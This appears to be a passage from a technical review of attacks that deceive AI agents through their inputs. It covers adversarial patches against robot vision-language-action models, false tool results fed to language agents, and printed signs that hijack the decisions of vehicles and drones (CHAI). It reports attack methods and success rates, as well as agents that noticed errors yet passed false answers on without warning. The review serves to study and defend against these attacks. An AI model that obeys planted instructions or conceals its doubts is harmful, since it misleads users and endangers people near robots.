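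The defence needs no retraining and no examples of attacks. The researchers set the threshold to keep false alarms below 5% on clean images with patches of random noise. They ran 100 trials per suite with seven patches against OpenVLA and three against π0, and also tested both models with a false second robot arm in view. These are the average success rates over the four suites.

| Condition | OpenVLA without defence | OpenVLA with defence | π0 without defence | π0 with defence |
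|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean scenes | 68.0% | 68.0% | 92.0% | 91.8% |
| Patches | 1.0% | 62.6% | 59.7% | 91.0% |
| False second arm | 4.0% | 60.3% | 45.3% | 83.0% |

The π0 average for patches combines very different results. Without the defence, two of the three patches did fairly little harm, while the third cut π0's success rate to 21%. The defence brought that back to 89%. A real robot arm running OpenVLA succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch and 5 of 20 with one. With the defence on, the software detected the patch in all 20 attacked trials, and the robot completed the task in 16 of them.

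A defence can be more sensitive when its false alarms do little harm, as was the case here. The detector wrongly flagged 1.7% of clean images for OpenVLA, so a task with 200 checks would produce about three false alarms. A ship's crew might switch off an alarm that was wrong that often, but here each alarm only hides a few parts of one image, and success on clean tasks hardly changed.

Wang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence, including one with full knowledge of how the detector works. Patches that still disrupted the robot remained detectable, and patches that escaped detection did little more harm than random noise. This is encouraging, but the test covered variants of one attack on one model in one suite. A different attack might do more harm while still escaping detection.

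A larger gap is that the joints show where the arm is but not where the cup is. A patch that makes the model misjudge an object but leaves its view of the arm intact would pass the check, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The check also has trouble telling an attack from an accident, since a knocked camera produces the same kind of mismatch, though that is still worth detecting.

*RECLAIM* (2026), also from November, doesn't use a second sensor. It uses the model's own attention and uncertainty about its actions to decide which part of the image to treat and how. Under one patch attack, it raised success from zero to 52.9%, and across four attacks its results ranged from 38% to 55%.

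### VLAGuard and paired views

VLAGuard, from August 2026, changes the model itself. It targets attention, which gives some parts of an image more weight than others when the model chooses an action. Attention weights add up to one, so more weight on a patch leaves less for the gripper and the object. Yin and Zhang found that OpenVLA's attention could stay on a patch for a whole task.

Their training uses two copies of the same model. The "teacher" stays frozen and receives a short clean sequence of images. The "student" receives the same sequence with a patch in it, and training adjusts only the student's vision encoder to minimise

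L = 0.5·L_feature + 1.0·L_attention + 0.3·L_geometry + 0.3·L_time

The first term keeps the student's visual features close to the teacher's, which preserves what the student learned earlier. The attention term measures how much the student's attention distribution differs from the teacher's at each step. The geometry term preserves the relations between parts of the image that are relevant to the instruction, and the last term makes attention shift from step to step as it would in a clean scene. Together, they train the student to attend to the same places it would without the patch. The robot needs no extra computation after training.

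In simulation, the strongest patch made the original OpenVLA fail every time. After defensive training, the model failed in 25.9% of trials, even though the researchers had redesigned the patch against the defended model with full access to its vision encoder. Most of the improvement came from the attention term, without which failures under attack rose to 87.5%.

In simulation, the defense barely raised the failure rate on clean tasks, from 23.2% to 23.3%. In 2,000 trials on a real arm, the original model succeeded in 71.6% of clean trials and 23.0% of patched ones, while the defended model succeeded in 67.4% of patched ones. The defended model was not tested in clean scenes on the real arm, so the defense's effect on clean tasks there is unknown.

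An earlier defence by Xu and colleagues also trained the vision encoder on pairs of clean and patched images, but it matched the overall representation of the scene instead of the attention behind each action. In Yin and Zhang's tests, a model with that defence failed in 96.6% of trials under the new patch. It also failed in 66.8% under the kind of patch it had trained on, so the new patch's unfamiliarity does not fully explain the failures. Yin and Zhang developed the competing defence, but the gap between the two is large.

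### Suspicion or insensitivity

A robot can resist an attack without detecting it. A robot that detects a possible forgery changes its behaviour, perhaps by relying on another sensor or by stopping, whereas one that is insensitive to the attack behaves as though the disturbance were absent. Insensitivity means that f(x′) ≈ f(x), where x is a clean image, x′ is the attacked version and f(x) is the model's response to x.

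VLAGuard trains a student model to match the features and attention of a teacher that received no patch, but its loss does not train the student to signal that a patch is present. The joint check produces such a signal, which an operator could log or use to stop the arm. Adversarial training in *Phantom Menace* is closer to VLAGuard than to the joint check in this respect, because the correct action for a corrupted image is the same as for a clean one.

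Insensitivity can still be useful, and it can extend beyond the exact disturbances used in training. The VLAGuard model failed in only about 25% of trials under three kinds of patch it wasn't trained on. But resisting patches doesn't show that a model can cope with a blurred or frozen camera.

Robot models also need some of this insensitivity for ordinary work. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that small changes not made by an attacker could sharply reduce performance. According to *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* (2026), a change of viewpoint cut OpenVLA's success from 76.5% to 1.1%. In Yin and Zhang's tests, a random patch roughly doubled OpenVLA's failures. Some of the apparent weakness to attack is therefore general fragility, and training on varied images is a sensible remedy for that.

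Training a model to resist interference can also teach it to ignore something it needs. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026), a study of attacks that change the lighting, provides the clearest evidence. After a small robot model, SmolVLA, was trained on images with wide random changes of colour, it resisted the attack almost completely in simulation, but it had apparently stopped using colour. When the researchers removed all colour from the images, the trained model's success rate in the suite with different objects stayed at about 90%, while the original model's fell from 89.4% to 10.0%.

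The loss did not show up on the benchmark because its tasks rarely depend on colour alone. The researchers also asked a real robot arm to pick up either a red or a blue ball. In normal light, with no attack, the original model succeeded in 78.8% of trials and the model trained with the defence succeeded in 48.8%. Nine in ten of the trained model's failures involved the wrong ball.

Watanabe and colleagues then varied brightness, saturation, contrast and sharpness during training, but not hue. SmolVLA succeeded in 95.0% of colour-dependent trials in normal light and 88.8% under attack. With the same training, π0.5 succeeded in only 51.3% and 55.0% respectively, not much better than picking a ball at random, although it already struggled to tell the colours apart without any defence. The narrower training worked for SmolVLA because the researchers knew which property the task needed. It still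 teaches a model to ignore some properties, so a developer who guesses wrong about which ones matter could repeat the original mistake.

A success rate alone cannot show whether a robot distrusts a patched scene or is just insensitive to the patch. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, recommend also comparing a model's confidence with how often it succeeds. If a robot reports 90% confidence in patched scenes but succeeds in 30% of them, its confidence is not a useful warning that it may be misreading the scene. The same comparison on clean scenes would reveal a robot that reports low confidence even when it usually succeeds.

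Correcting for a bad signal can make a robot succeed more often but also disturb more of its surroundings. Suh and colleagues replaced the features from a blacked-out scene camera with the average features of normal images. π0.5's success rate rose from 22.7% to 64.7%, but the share of trials in which it displaced other objects doubled from 6.7% to 13.3%. They suggest that the blackout had made the robot move less, and that the model may have treated the replacement as a valid view. They also point to ActFovea, which checks, while the robot works, whether its images, joint state and actions are consistent. It can trigger a safe failure when the camera feed repeats old images. This is closer to suspicion than anything that training on corrupted images has produced.

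## False results returned to tool-using agents

A false tool result is a form of sensor deception that affects a software agent much as a forged satellite signal affects a ship. Tool results can also carry hidden commands, but the ones discussed here contain only false information, which a filter that looks for commands would not detect.

### Why a tool result is hard to doubt

An agent usually calls a tool because it lacks the answer, so it has little to compare the result with. For example, an invoice agent that looks up a supplier's account number has no expectation of what the number should be. The result also arrives in the expected form, in reply to the agent's own question.

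Even an agent that has its own answer is often right to defer. Suppose the model is right with probability q and the tool with probability r, and their errors are independent. If they disagree and exactly one of them is right, the odds that it is the tool are

r(1 − q) : q(1 − r)

When a model that is right 55% of the time disagrees with a tool that is right 95% of the time, the odds favour the tool by about 16 to 1. If someone has corrupted the tool so that it is right only 30% of the time, the odds are nearly 3 to 1 against it. The agent should believe the tool only in the first case, but it can seldom tell from a single result which case it is in.

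Robots that plan with a language model can have the same problem when other software describes their surroundings to them. But in *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that false descriptions influenced the robots' plans more often than they changed their final actions.

### Faithful, misleading and absent evidence

Comparing an agent's performance with good and bad tool results shows that bad results hurt, but not whether the agent would have done better without the tool. To test that too, *Don't Blindly Trust It* (June 2026) compared performance when the tool returned faithful evidence, misleading evidence or no evidence. Only the tool's output changed, while the agent's prompt, permitted actions and eight-step limit stayed the same.

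The two main tests were HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one page, and FEVER, in which the agent judges whether a claim is true. The HotpotQA score is F1, which measures the overlap between the words of the agent's answer and those of the correct one. It equals 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the agent's words that appear in the correct answer and R is the share of the correct answer's words that the agent gave. The FEVER score is accuracy.

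| Test and model | Faithful evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 11.4 | 0.3 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 |

In every row, the agent did worse with misleading evidence than with none. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o had the highest score without evidence. Faithful search raised that score by 13 points, while misleading search lowered it by 50. Llama's drop there means little, because it already failed almost every question without evidence.

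The misleading condition was severe because the search tool kept returning text from the wrong pages. GPT-4o used 7.81 of its eight steps on average, and the FEVER scores are below what guessing among a few possible verdicts should give. Many of the agents were therefore probably still searching or reporting insufficient evidence, rather than believing something false. That is still a failure, because the same agents answered from memory when the tool returned nothing. Similarly, a robot camera that freezes does more harm than one that goes black.

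The result also held in less extreme conditions. When the search returned wrong pages that were closely related to the question, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5, less than half its score with no evidence. A better search tool raised its score with faithful evidence to 54.9 but left the other two scores almost unchanged. In a small trial on school mathematics problems, the same model got 83% right with a working calculator, 52% without a usable result and 14% with a faulty calculator.

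When only the first search misled the agent, Qwen2.5-7B could recover, scoring 39.1, not far below the 44.8 it reached with faithful evidence throughout. But agents do not always recover when true evidence is available. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built small artificial internets and put one false article at the top of an agent's first search results, leaving all the true articles in place. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, from 48.4% to 16.7%. GPT-5 made an average of 6.61 tool calls per question, compared with 6.45 without the false article, and the models remained confident in their wrong answers. People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, although this was a small sample from one of the artificial worlds.

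The difference may come from what the first result gave the agent. In the HotpotQA test, the first result was a page about the wrong thing, which left the question unanswered and gave the agent a reason to search again. In *Synthetic Web*, it was a detailed false answer, so the agent had no obvious reason to keep searching. This is only a plausible explanation, because the two experiments used different models and tasks. If it is right, a deceiver who supplies a complete answer does not need to control the later results.

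### What remains after the agent rejects a result

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent that its tools may be unreliable. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, this warning raised HotpotQA scores by 1.4 to 5.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, a small gain compared with the damage from false results. Runs in which the model hedged more at the first step were more likely to fail, so the models could express uncertainty and still follow the bad evidence.

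The researchers also tried an automatic check, which worked as follows:

1. The software ran each query twice and collected the two sets of words, A and B.
2. It computed their overlap, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, which is the number of words in both divided by the number in either.
3. If the overlap was at least 0.5, the agent received the result. Otherwise it received a message that the search had found nothing.

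In the recorded tests with Qwen2.5-7B, the check let no false results through, but it also blocked many good ones. If a share c of results is false and the two draws are independent, both draws are good with probability (1 − c)². This probability is 49%, 25% and 9% when c is 30%, 50% and 70%, and the check accepted 51%, 23% and 8% of results at those values of c.

The check caught every false result, but it raised Qwen's score by only 0.5, 3.6 and 5.9 points at the three rates, and it lowered Llama's by 1.7, 3.3 and 4.8 points. This is because the check does not supply an answer, so the agent has to use its fallback, which here is whatever the model can remember.

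A rough calculation shows how much the fallback matters. Let T, F and M be a model's scores with faithful, absent and misleading evidence. Rejecting a false result gains F − M, while rejecting a good one loses T − F. The check rejects a good first result whenever the second draw is false, so the expected change is

c(F − M) − c(1 − c)(T − F)

With half the results false, this gives Qwen 0.5 × 17.6 − 0.25 × 22.5, or about +3 points. Llama can do little without its tools, so it gains only 2.8 points for each false result rejected and loses 36.2 for each good one, which gives nearly −8. The calculation ignores that one run mixes several results, and it overstates Llama's loss, but it correctly shows Qwen gaining and Llama losing. A check that catches every false result can therefore still make an agent worse if it also rejects good results and the agent can do little without its tools.

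The same pattern appears within a single model. At a 50% corruption rate, the check raised Qwen's success by 26.7 percentage points on the questions Qwen could answer without evidence. On the rest, success fell by 2.9 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Other ways of dividing the questions gave similar results, though they did not consistently meet the statistical standard the researchers had set in advance.

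Asking twice is also a weak defence against an attacker, because the second query is not an independent check. It worked here because the corruption varied between draws. If somebody has altered a database record, both queries return the same false record and the results overlap perfectly.

### Newer models

Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o are old models, and it would be reasonable to hope that their successors are harder to mislead. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, from September 2026, provides the broadest test of this. The researchers altered the results of a web search, a program that runs code, and a second AI model that summarised documents for the first. They reported two rates:

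- adoption rate = (runs in which the final answer used the false content) / (runs in which the false content reached the agent)
- override rate = the same ratio, counting only the items that the model answers correctly without the tool

The override rate is the better measure of misplaced trust, because it is reasonable for an agent to rely on its tool when it doesn't know the answer. Across 14 models, plausible false search results had an average adoption rate of 68.0% and an average override rate of 56.4%. For example, all 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after a false search result. Override rates were lower for the code tool (33.5%) and the summaries (26.8%).

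A smaller test covered four stronger models on 90 questions, with one run per condition.

| Model | Correct without search | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.9% | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.6% | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.0% | 48.9% | 34.9% |

The sample is too small to rank the models, but each abandoned at least a third of its initially correct answers. The false results are unlikely to have corrected many wrong answers, so these models, too, would probably have done better without the search. They seem less easily misled than GPT-4o was, although the tests differ too much for an exact comparison.

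More capable models aren't reliably more cautious. In the September study, larger models usually adopted fewer false results, but not with every tool. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, found the opposite trend among small Qwen2.5 models that could consult a separate neural network to classify scientific papers. The model with 1.5 billion parameters gave the same answer as the network in about 60% of cases, and the model with 7 billion did so in 98%. The network made many mistakes, and the larger model usually ignored a second reading designed to flag them. The instructions encouraged the models to use the tools, which may have made them more deferential.

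Models are less likely to accept some absurd results. When the altered search results contained an unrelated answer, such as a number where the question asked for a person, the adoption rate fell from 68.0% to 12.6%. When the code tool returned a moderately wrong number with the sign reversed, the rate was 14.7%, compared with 56.3% when the sign was right. Models can miss an absurd result when recognizing it requires spatial reasoning. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case where a tool approved a physically impossible arrangement and none of the tested models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, objected.

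More troubling, an agent can notice the error and still pass it on. Two Qwen models with visible reasoning mentioned the correct number in 64% and 73% of the runs in which they gave the code tool's wrong one. Across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the final answers that used false content included a warning about it. The figure was 1.5% without Muse-Glimmer-30B, the model that gave most of the warnings. A user who sees only the final answer would therefore rarely learn that the agent had doubts.

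Instructions helped these newer models only a little, as they had the older ones. Telling six of the models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls reduced adoption from 75.4% to 70.0% for search and from 40.2% to 30.4% for code, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tool results were genuine. Telling them to compare results with their own knowledge reduced search adoption further, to 67.6%, but lowered accuracy with genuine results from 94.2% to 90.9%, so the agents became more suspicious without becoming much better at judging which results to suspect.

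### Does a tool result carry special authority?

An agent might trust a false result because of what it contains or because a tool returned it. This distinction matters for agents with a memory, because an agent may store a guess that a tool later returns as a record. The guess may then look better supported than it was, although nobody has checked it.

*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) reports three studies of this question, run on Claude Opus 5 in August 2026. The model had to give the colour code assigned to a named item, choosing one of three codes or abstaining. The correct code appeared in the conversation only when a planted code happened to be correct. In the trials below, a false code appeared either in a tool result or in ordinary text.

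| Study | Adopted from a tool result | Adopted from text | What the text was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 August | 14 of 24 | 0 of 22 | An earlier statement by the assistant |
| 13 August | 7 of 24 | 0 of 24 | An earlier statement by the assistant |
| 14 August | 57 of 60 | 60 of 60 | A record that the user had announced in advance |

The first two studies seem to show that Claude trusts tools over text. The 13 August study, a replication, met a criterion fixed in advance. If the form of the message made no difference, all seven adoptions would fall on the tool-result side about 1 time in 200.

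The 14 August study undercuts that reading by using a stronger comparison. In the earlier studies, the user had told the model to retrieve a record, and the tool returned it. The assistant's statement was an unsupported remark that nobody had asked for, and it produced no false codes, the same result as in 24 trials with no claim at all. The tool result and the text therefore differed in relevance to the task as well as in form. In the 14 August study, the user announced both a tool record and a text record and told the model to inspect them. The false code then worked at least as well from plain text.

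The earlier difference was real, but the model may have been using whatever the user had identified as a source, rather than placing special trust in tools. The last study doesn't prove that tool results and text carry equal weight, because the model adopted the false information in almost every trial, which left little room for tool results to have a greater effect.

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, the September study of 14 models, six of the models adopted a wrong number 40.2% of the time when it came from the code tool but only 1.8% of the time when the user supplied it. For search, the rates were 75.4% from the tool and 77.4% from the user. These results are similarly puzzling, because a general tendency to trust tools over users should produce a gap in both tests. The prompt in the code test also told the agent to use the tool, so the instruction may again explain some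 of the difference.

Bronder's results cover one model and one artificial task, and they were unstable. The adoption rate from tool results halved in four days, and Bronder could not establish why. The rate also varied with the colour; on 9 August the model adopted one false code in all eight trials and another in only two of eight. More fundamentally, the model had no evidence that the record was false, so using it may have been a competent response to the task rather than a sign of gullibility.

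A label warning that the record was unchecked did not help, and the false code still succeeded in 15 of 24 trials. When the record was correct, the model used it in only 3 of 12 trials with the label, compared with 11 of 12 without it. The labelled record also differed in several other ways, so the label itself may not be responsible.

An independent source made a much larger difference. In a separate run, Bronder gave Claude Opus 5 a tool that could verify the code. The model used it in all 144 trials and never adopted a false code in the 96 trials that contained one. This run also changed the wording of the task, and the verifier was free and always correct. The result shows that the model will use a good check when one is readily available, but not how it behaves when checking is slow, expensive or fallible.

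### Tools that run normally and return wrong results

An agent's software can usually detect a tool that crashes, but it has much more trouble detecting one that finishes normally and returns a wrong answer, even if nobody has tampered with the tool. *RSure-Agent* (October 2026) measured how often this happens to agents that analyse satellite and aerial images. In one example, a tool measured the area of some small vehicles as 507 square metres because it had included a swimming pool. After a correction, it returned 34 square metres.

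One study examined 1,229 runs from three benchmarks. In 88% to 92% of tasks, the agent depended on a tool's report about the images. Of those tasks, 23% to 41% contained at least one wrong result from a tool that had reported no problem. The error reached the final answer in 82% to 93% of the affected tasks. No attacker was involved in these runs, but the figures suggest that an attacker would meet little resistance.

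RSure-Agent, the system that the researchers built in response, examines each result before the agent can use it.

1. The tool has to return evidence of how it reached the result, such as the outlines of the objects it counted, the thresholds it used and the number of valid pixels.
2. A program checks that the required evidence is present, that the numbers and coordinates are valid, and that the call does not repeat an earlier one.
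3. The system looks up how that tool has performed on similar tasks. Its reliability score is (s + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of past calls and s is the number of valid calls in tasks that ended with a correct answer. The added constants prevent a tool with a short record from scoring exactly 0 or 1.
4. A second copy of the agent's model, which cannot see the agent's earlier reasoning, compares the result with the image and the evidence. It accepts the result, asks for more evidence or rejects it. A low reliability score makes it check more strictly.
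5. The agent writes its final answer in a fresh context that contains the task and only the accepted results.

With GPT-5 as the underlying model, this reduced the share of wrong results that reached the final answer.

| Benchmark | Without the checks | With the checks |
|---|---|---|
| EarthBench | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| ThinkGeo | 93.4% | 71.2% |
| TerraLogic | 96.8% | 75.5% |

The two columns cover somewhat different tasks, because each includes only tasks where that version of the agent received a wrong result. Accuracy also rose, from 64.9% to 68.1% on EarthBench and from 26.4% to 31.4% on TerraLogic. On EarthBench, the checks added fairly little overhead, using about 19% more text processing and 4% more time. Even with the checks, roughly seven in ten wrong results still led to a wrong answer.

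The checks would probably be weaker against deliberate deception. The evidence comes from the same tool as the result, so an attacker who controls the tool could falsify both. The verifier can still compare them with the original image, but it is the same model as the agent and may misread the image in the same way. The invoice agent has no comparable check, because it can see the supplier's account only through the database.

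RSure-Agent also depends on its fallback. In 520 tasks, the agent asked for more evidence and then obtained a result that passed the checks, but it answered only 246 correctly. One task was to find the average temperature of the Sahara from June to September 2018, but the images stopped in August. The agent noticed the gap before its first tool call, correctly averaged the images it had, and tried another method that also lacked the necessary data. It had to choose an option, so it chose the one closest to its incomplete average, and that option was wrong.

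## Printed signs that a vehicle or drone obeys

A printed sign can mislead a vehicle even when its camera works and its model reads the words correctly, if the model treats a stranger's sign as an order. The best-known evidence comes from *CHAI* ("command hijacking against embodied AI"), in which Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested vehicles and drones whose decisions come from vision-language models. Such a model takes in images and text and writes a decision, such as "brake", which ordinary control software carries out.

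### What CHAI tested

The researchers used four settings:

- **Emergency landing.** A drone chooses between two rooftops, one empty and one crowded.
- **Driving.** A research system called DriveLM answers a series of questions about six camera images and then picks an action. In a typical scene, pedestrians are crossing and the car should brake.
- **Aerial tracking.** A drone system called CloudTrack looks for a described vehicle, such as a police car. A detector finds candidate cars, and the vision-language model decides which one fits.
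- **A real robotic vehicle.** A small car drives through a university building and should stop because another vehicle is in its way.

The researchers tested each setting with GPT-4o and with InternVL2.5 8B, an openly available model. An attack counted as a success only if the model gave the answer the attacker wanted, not just any wrong answer. The highest reported success rates were 95.5% for tracking, 81.8% for driving, 72.8% for landing and at least 87% on the real vehicle. But the paper's own results table shows no more than 92.5% for tracking, and UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* gives 68.1% for landing.

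The signs also worked on images that the researchers had not used to design them. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026), a conference presentation of the same work, gives these rates for new images and for the real vehicle, which the researchers tested with signs in two positions.

| Setting | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
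| Tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Real vehicle | 4.3% | 87.8% and 92.5% | 17.4% | 54.3% and 42.1% |

InternVL often gave the attacker's answer with no sign present, so its raw rates overstate what the signs did. Let a be the rate with a sign and b the rate without one. If a sign never prevents an error, the share of other decisions that it changed is

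(a − b) / (1 − b)

In driving, the attack succeeded about 27% of the time against InternVL and 82% against GPT-4o. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was more vulnerable on new images because it reads text better.

The baseline was SceneTAP, an earlier attack that also puts misleading text in a scene. Against GPT-4o, SceneTAP succeeded in 6.3% of landing trials and CHAI in 72.8%. In tracking trials, the rates were 77.0% and 92.0%. The claim that CHAI is up to ten times as effective therefore depends on the landing task, because SceneTAP already worked well in tracking.

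Most of these figures measure how often the agent planned the action on the sign, not how often it carried it out. Even the real vehicle's rates come from decisions about photographs taken with its camera. The exception is a simulated flight in which the drone always landed on the safer roof when there was no sign, but landed on the hazardous roof in 92% of runs when there was one. The attacker in these tests also had the advantages of knowing the agent's instructions and being able to query the model beforehand.

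### Why the case straddles the line

GPT-4o's explanations suggest that it had the facts it needed to refuse. In one example of reasoning deception, a test with the robotic vehicle, it identified the vehicle ahead and noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but told the car to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe. In another, it obeyed a genuine stop sign when no other sign was present, but followed a planted sign when both were in view.

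A sign's appearance also mattered. Burbano and colleagues compared signs with only effective words, only an effective appearance, or both. These are the results for GPT-4o. The driving figures cover only trials in which the attacker wanted the car to proceed.

| Setting | Effective appearance only | Effective words only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 6.3% | 25.5% | 72.8% |
| Tracking | 0% | 86.5% | 92.0% |
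| Driving | 58.3% | 66.2% | 84.2% |

The words mattered more than the sign's appearance in every setting, but in the landing task the right appearance nearly tripled the success rate. According to UC Santa Cruz, the researchers don't yet know why. Appearance might affect perception, by helping the model read the sign, or inference, by making the words seem more official or relevant. A researcher could test this by asking the model to copy out each sign before deciding. If it copied two versions correctly but obeyed only one, legibility would not explain the difference.

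The planted sign also plays a different role in each task. In the driving task it acts as an instruction, and in the landing task it marks a dangerous roof as safe. In the tracking task it falsely labels a civilian car as a police car, which is more like a disguise and might fool a person too. The best remedy for a false label is probably an independent check, such as the police force's own record of where its cars are. For an instruction, the agent has to determine who is entitled to give it.

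Signs exploit a model's ability to read, unlike unreadable adversarial patches. In a small comparison using another model, LLaVA, a patch covering about 5% of the image succeeded in only 10% of landing trials.

### Other robots and newer models

Printed text can also mislead robot arms. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) asked three models to plan how an arm should sort fruit and vegetables into baskets, using photographs of a real workspace with a printed note in view. In 1,800 attack trials per model, the notes succeeded 27.0% of the time with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. A neutral note never produced the attacker's result.

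Generic labels never worked either. Notes purportedly from an operator, a control system or a safety authority succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the user's command. A more explicit command did not protect against the attack. Gemini followed the attacker in 21.3% of trials when the user only named a basket for the fruit, but in 41.2% when the user stated the full sorting rule, perhaps because there was then a rule for the notes to replace.

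In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. This shows that the models had read the notes, but Samarakoon and colleagues slightly overstate the evidence when they call this "conscious" compromise. The required answer format put the explanation after the choice of basket, so the model may have been justifying a decision it had already made. The researchers attribute Qwen's low rate to inattention to text, not better judgement, although Qwen mentioned and rejected the note in about a fifth of the trials where the attack failed.

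In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) report success rates of 80% to 98% for six older models guiding a real ground vehicle. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained the attacker's target word. This measure is looser than CHAI's because a model could repeat the word while refusing to obey.

A low attack success rate can also be misleading if the model ignores every sign. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested this in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* by including helpful text, such as copyright notices and a warning of wet paint, as well as misleading text. Most of their tests involved agents that edit pictures or handle household objects. The table shows how often four of the seven models followed each kind of text, with and without the researchers' defence.

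| Model | Misleading, no defence | Helpful, no defence | Misleading, with defence | Helpful, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0% | 3.7% | 0% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 45.3% | 0.7% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 65.0% | 0.7% | 99.0% |

Without the defence, GPT-5 followed none of the planted text, but it also ignored nearly all the helpful text. A car that behaved this way would resist a planted sign but might also ignore a genuine road closure. The planted text in this test was fairly plain, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5 would resist signs designed as carefully as CHAI's. None of these studies covers the strongest models now in use.

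### Defences that researchers have tested

The simplest defence is to stop the model from acting on text in the scene. Samarakoon and colleagues tried telling the model to ignore such text, using a separate call to the same model to check its plan, and covering all detected text before passing the image to the model. The table gives the attack success rates with these defences in place.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
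|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Second check of the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Covering the text | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Covering the text stopped every attack and did not impair the sorting task, but that task never required the robot to read. The researchers warn that the same defences could be harmful where a robot needs to read shelf labels or medicine packets. A driver can't ignore all text either, because stop signs and road closure notices use text.

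More selective filters have not solved this problem. Ling and colleagues compared strict defences, which suppress all text, with loose ones, which suppress only text that seems harmful or irrelevant. Strict defences protected best but removed signs the vehicle might need. Loose defences kept more of those signs but let more attacks through, because a planted sign need not contain a suspicious word. In Chang and colleagues' image-editing tests, a filter for embedded instructions cut the success of both misleading and helpful text to zero.

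In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) describe software that finds the text most likely to affect a model's answer, replaces it with two different irrelevant texts, and checks whether the answers agree. They report a recovery rate of 67.9% to 75.0% and a harm rate of 0.5% to 1.1% on image benchmarks. Driving would be a harder test, because the text most likely to affect a driving decision is often a real road sign.

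The defence by Chang and colleagues instead tries to judge each sign:

1. One call to the model lists all the text and symbols in the scene that might be relevant.
2. A second call compares them with the user's instruction and a set of safety rules for that kind of task, then labels them helpful or misleading.
3. A third call makes the plan. It follows the sign if the label is "helpful", and otherwise disregards the sign and follows the user.

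Separating these steps made models follow helpful text much more often, as the earlier table shows, though one small model, DeepSeek-VL, still followed only 38% of it. In one driving example, an unprotected agent drove on despite a road-closed sign, while the protected agent stopped. In another, the unprotected agent turned because of a direction in an advertisement, which the protected agent ignored.

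The three calls take longer than one, which matters in a moving car. More fundamentally, the second call classifies a sign by its meaning and its fit with the scene, without any record of who put it there. A convincing false prohibition could still be labeled "helpful", and the third call would then override the user's instruction. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may exploit authoritative phrasing.

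Burbano and colleagues proposed defences against CHAI but did not test them. They suggested filtering images or outputs, training models to resist planted commands, and adapting methods that give mathematical guarantees against patches. According to UC Santa Cruz, the group also plans to study ways to authenticate text and to check that instructions are consistent with a robot's mission and safety.

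### Telling a valid sign from a planted one

Ordinary road signs have no equivalent of the tags that let a receiver check Galileo's satellite messages. Burbano and colleagues argue that authentication suits closed settings, such as a home where a device can recognize every member of the household, but works poorly on a public street, where a car may need to obey a stranger directing traffic around roadworks. A vehicle therefore has to rely on less certain clues.

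A vehicle can check a sign's design before obeying it. Road signs follow fixed designs, so a handwritten note should carry less weight, but an attacker can copy a design. A map of known signs is a better check because printing a false sign doesn't change the map, though maps omit new and temporary signs. Location also helps, since a sign on a post at a junction is more credible than the same words on an advertisement. Finally, the sign may conflict with what the vehicle detects, such as people in the road the sign directs it to enter.

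A single clue may be weak evidence that a sign was planted. Suppose a car passes 10,000 genuine signs for every planted one, and its map omits 2% of the genuine signs and all the planted ones. Among the signs missing from the map, 5% of genuine ones and 80% of planted ones have a non-standard form. Among the signs that are both missing from the map and non-standard, 1% of genuine ones and 90% of planted ones conflict with visible people.

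| Signs that remain after each test | Genuine | Planted |
|---|---|---|
| All signs | 10,000 | 1 |
| Missing from the map | 200 | 1 |
| Also non-standard in form | 10 | 0.8 |
| Also in conflict with visible people | 0.1 | 0.72 |

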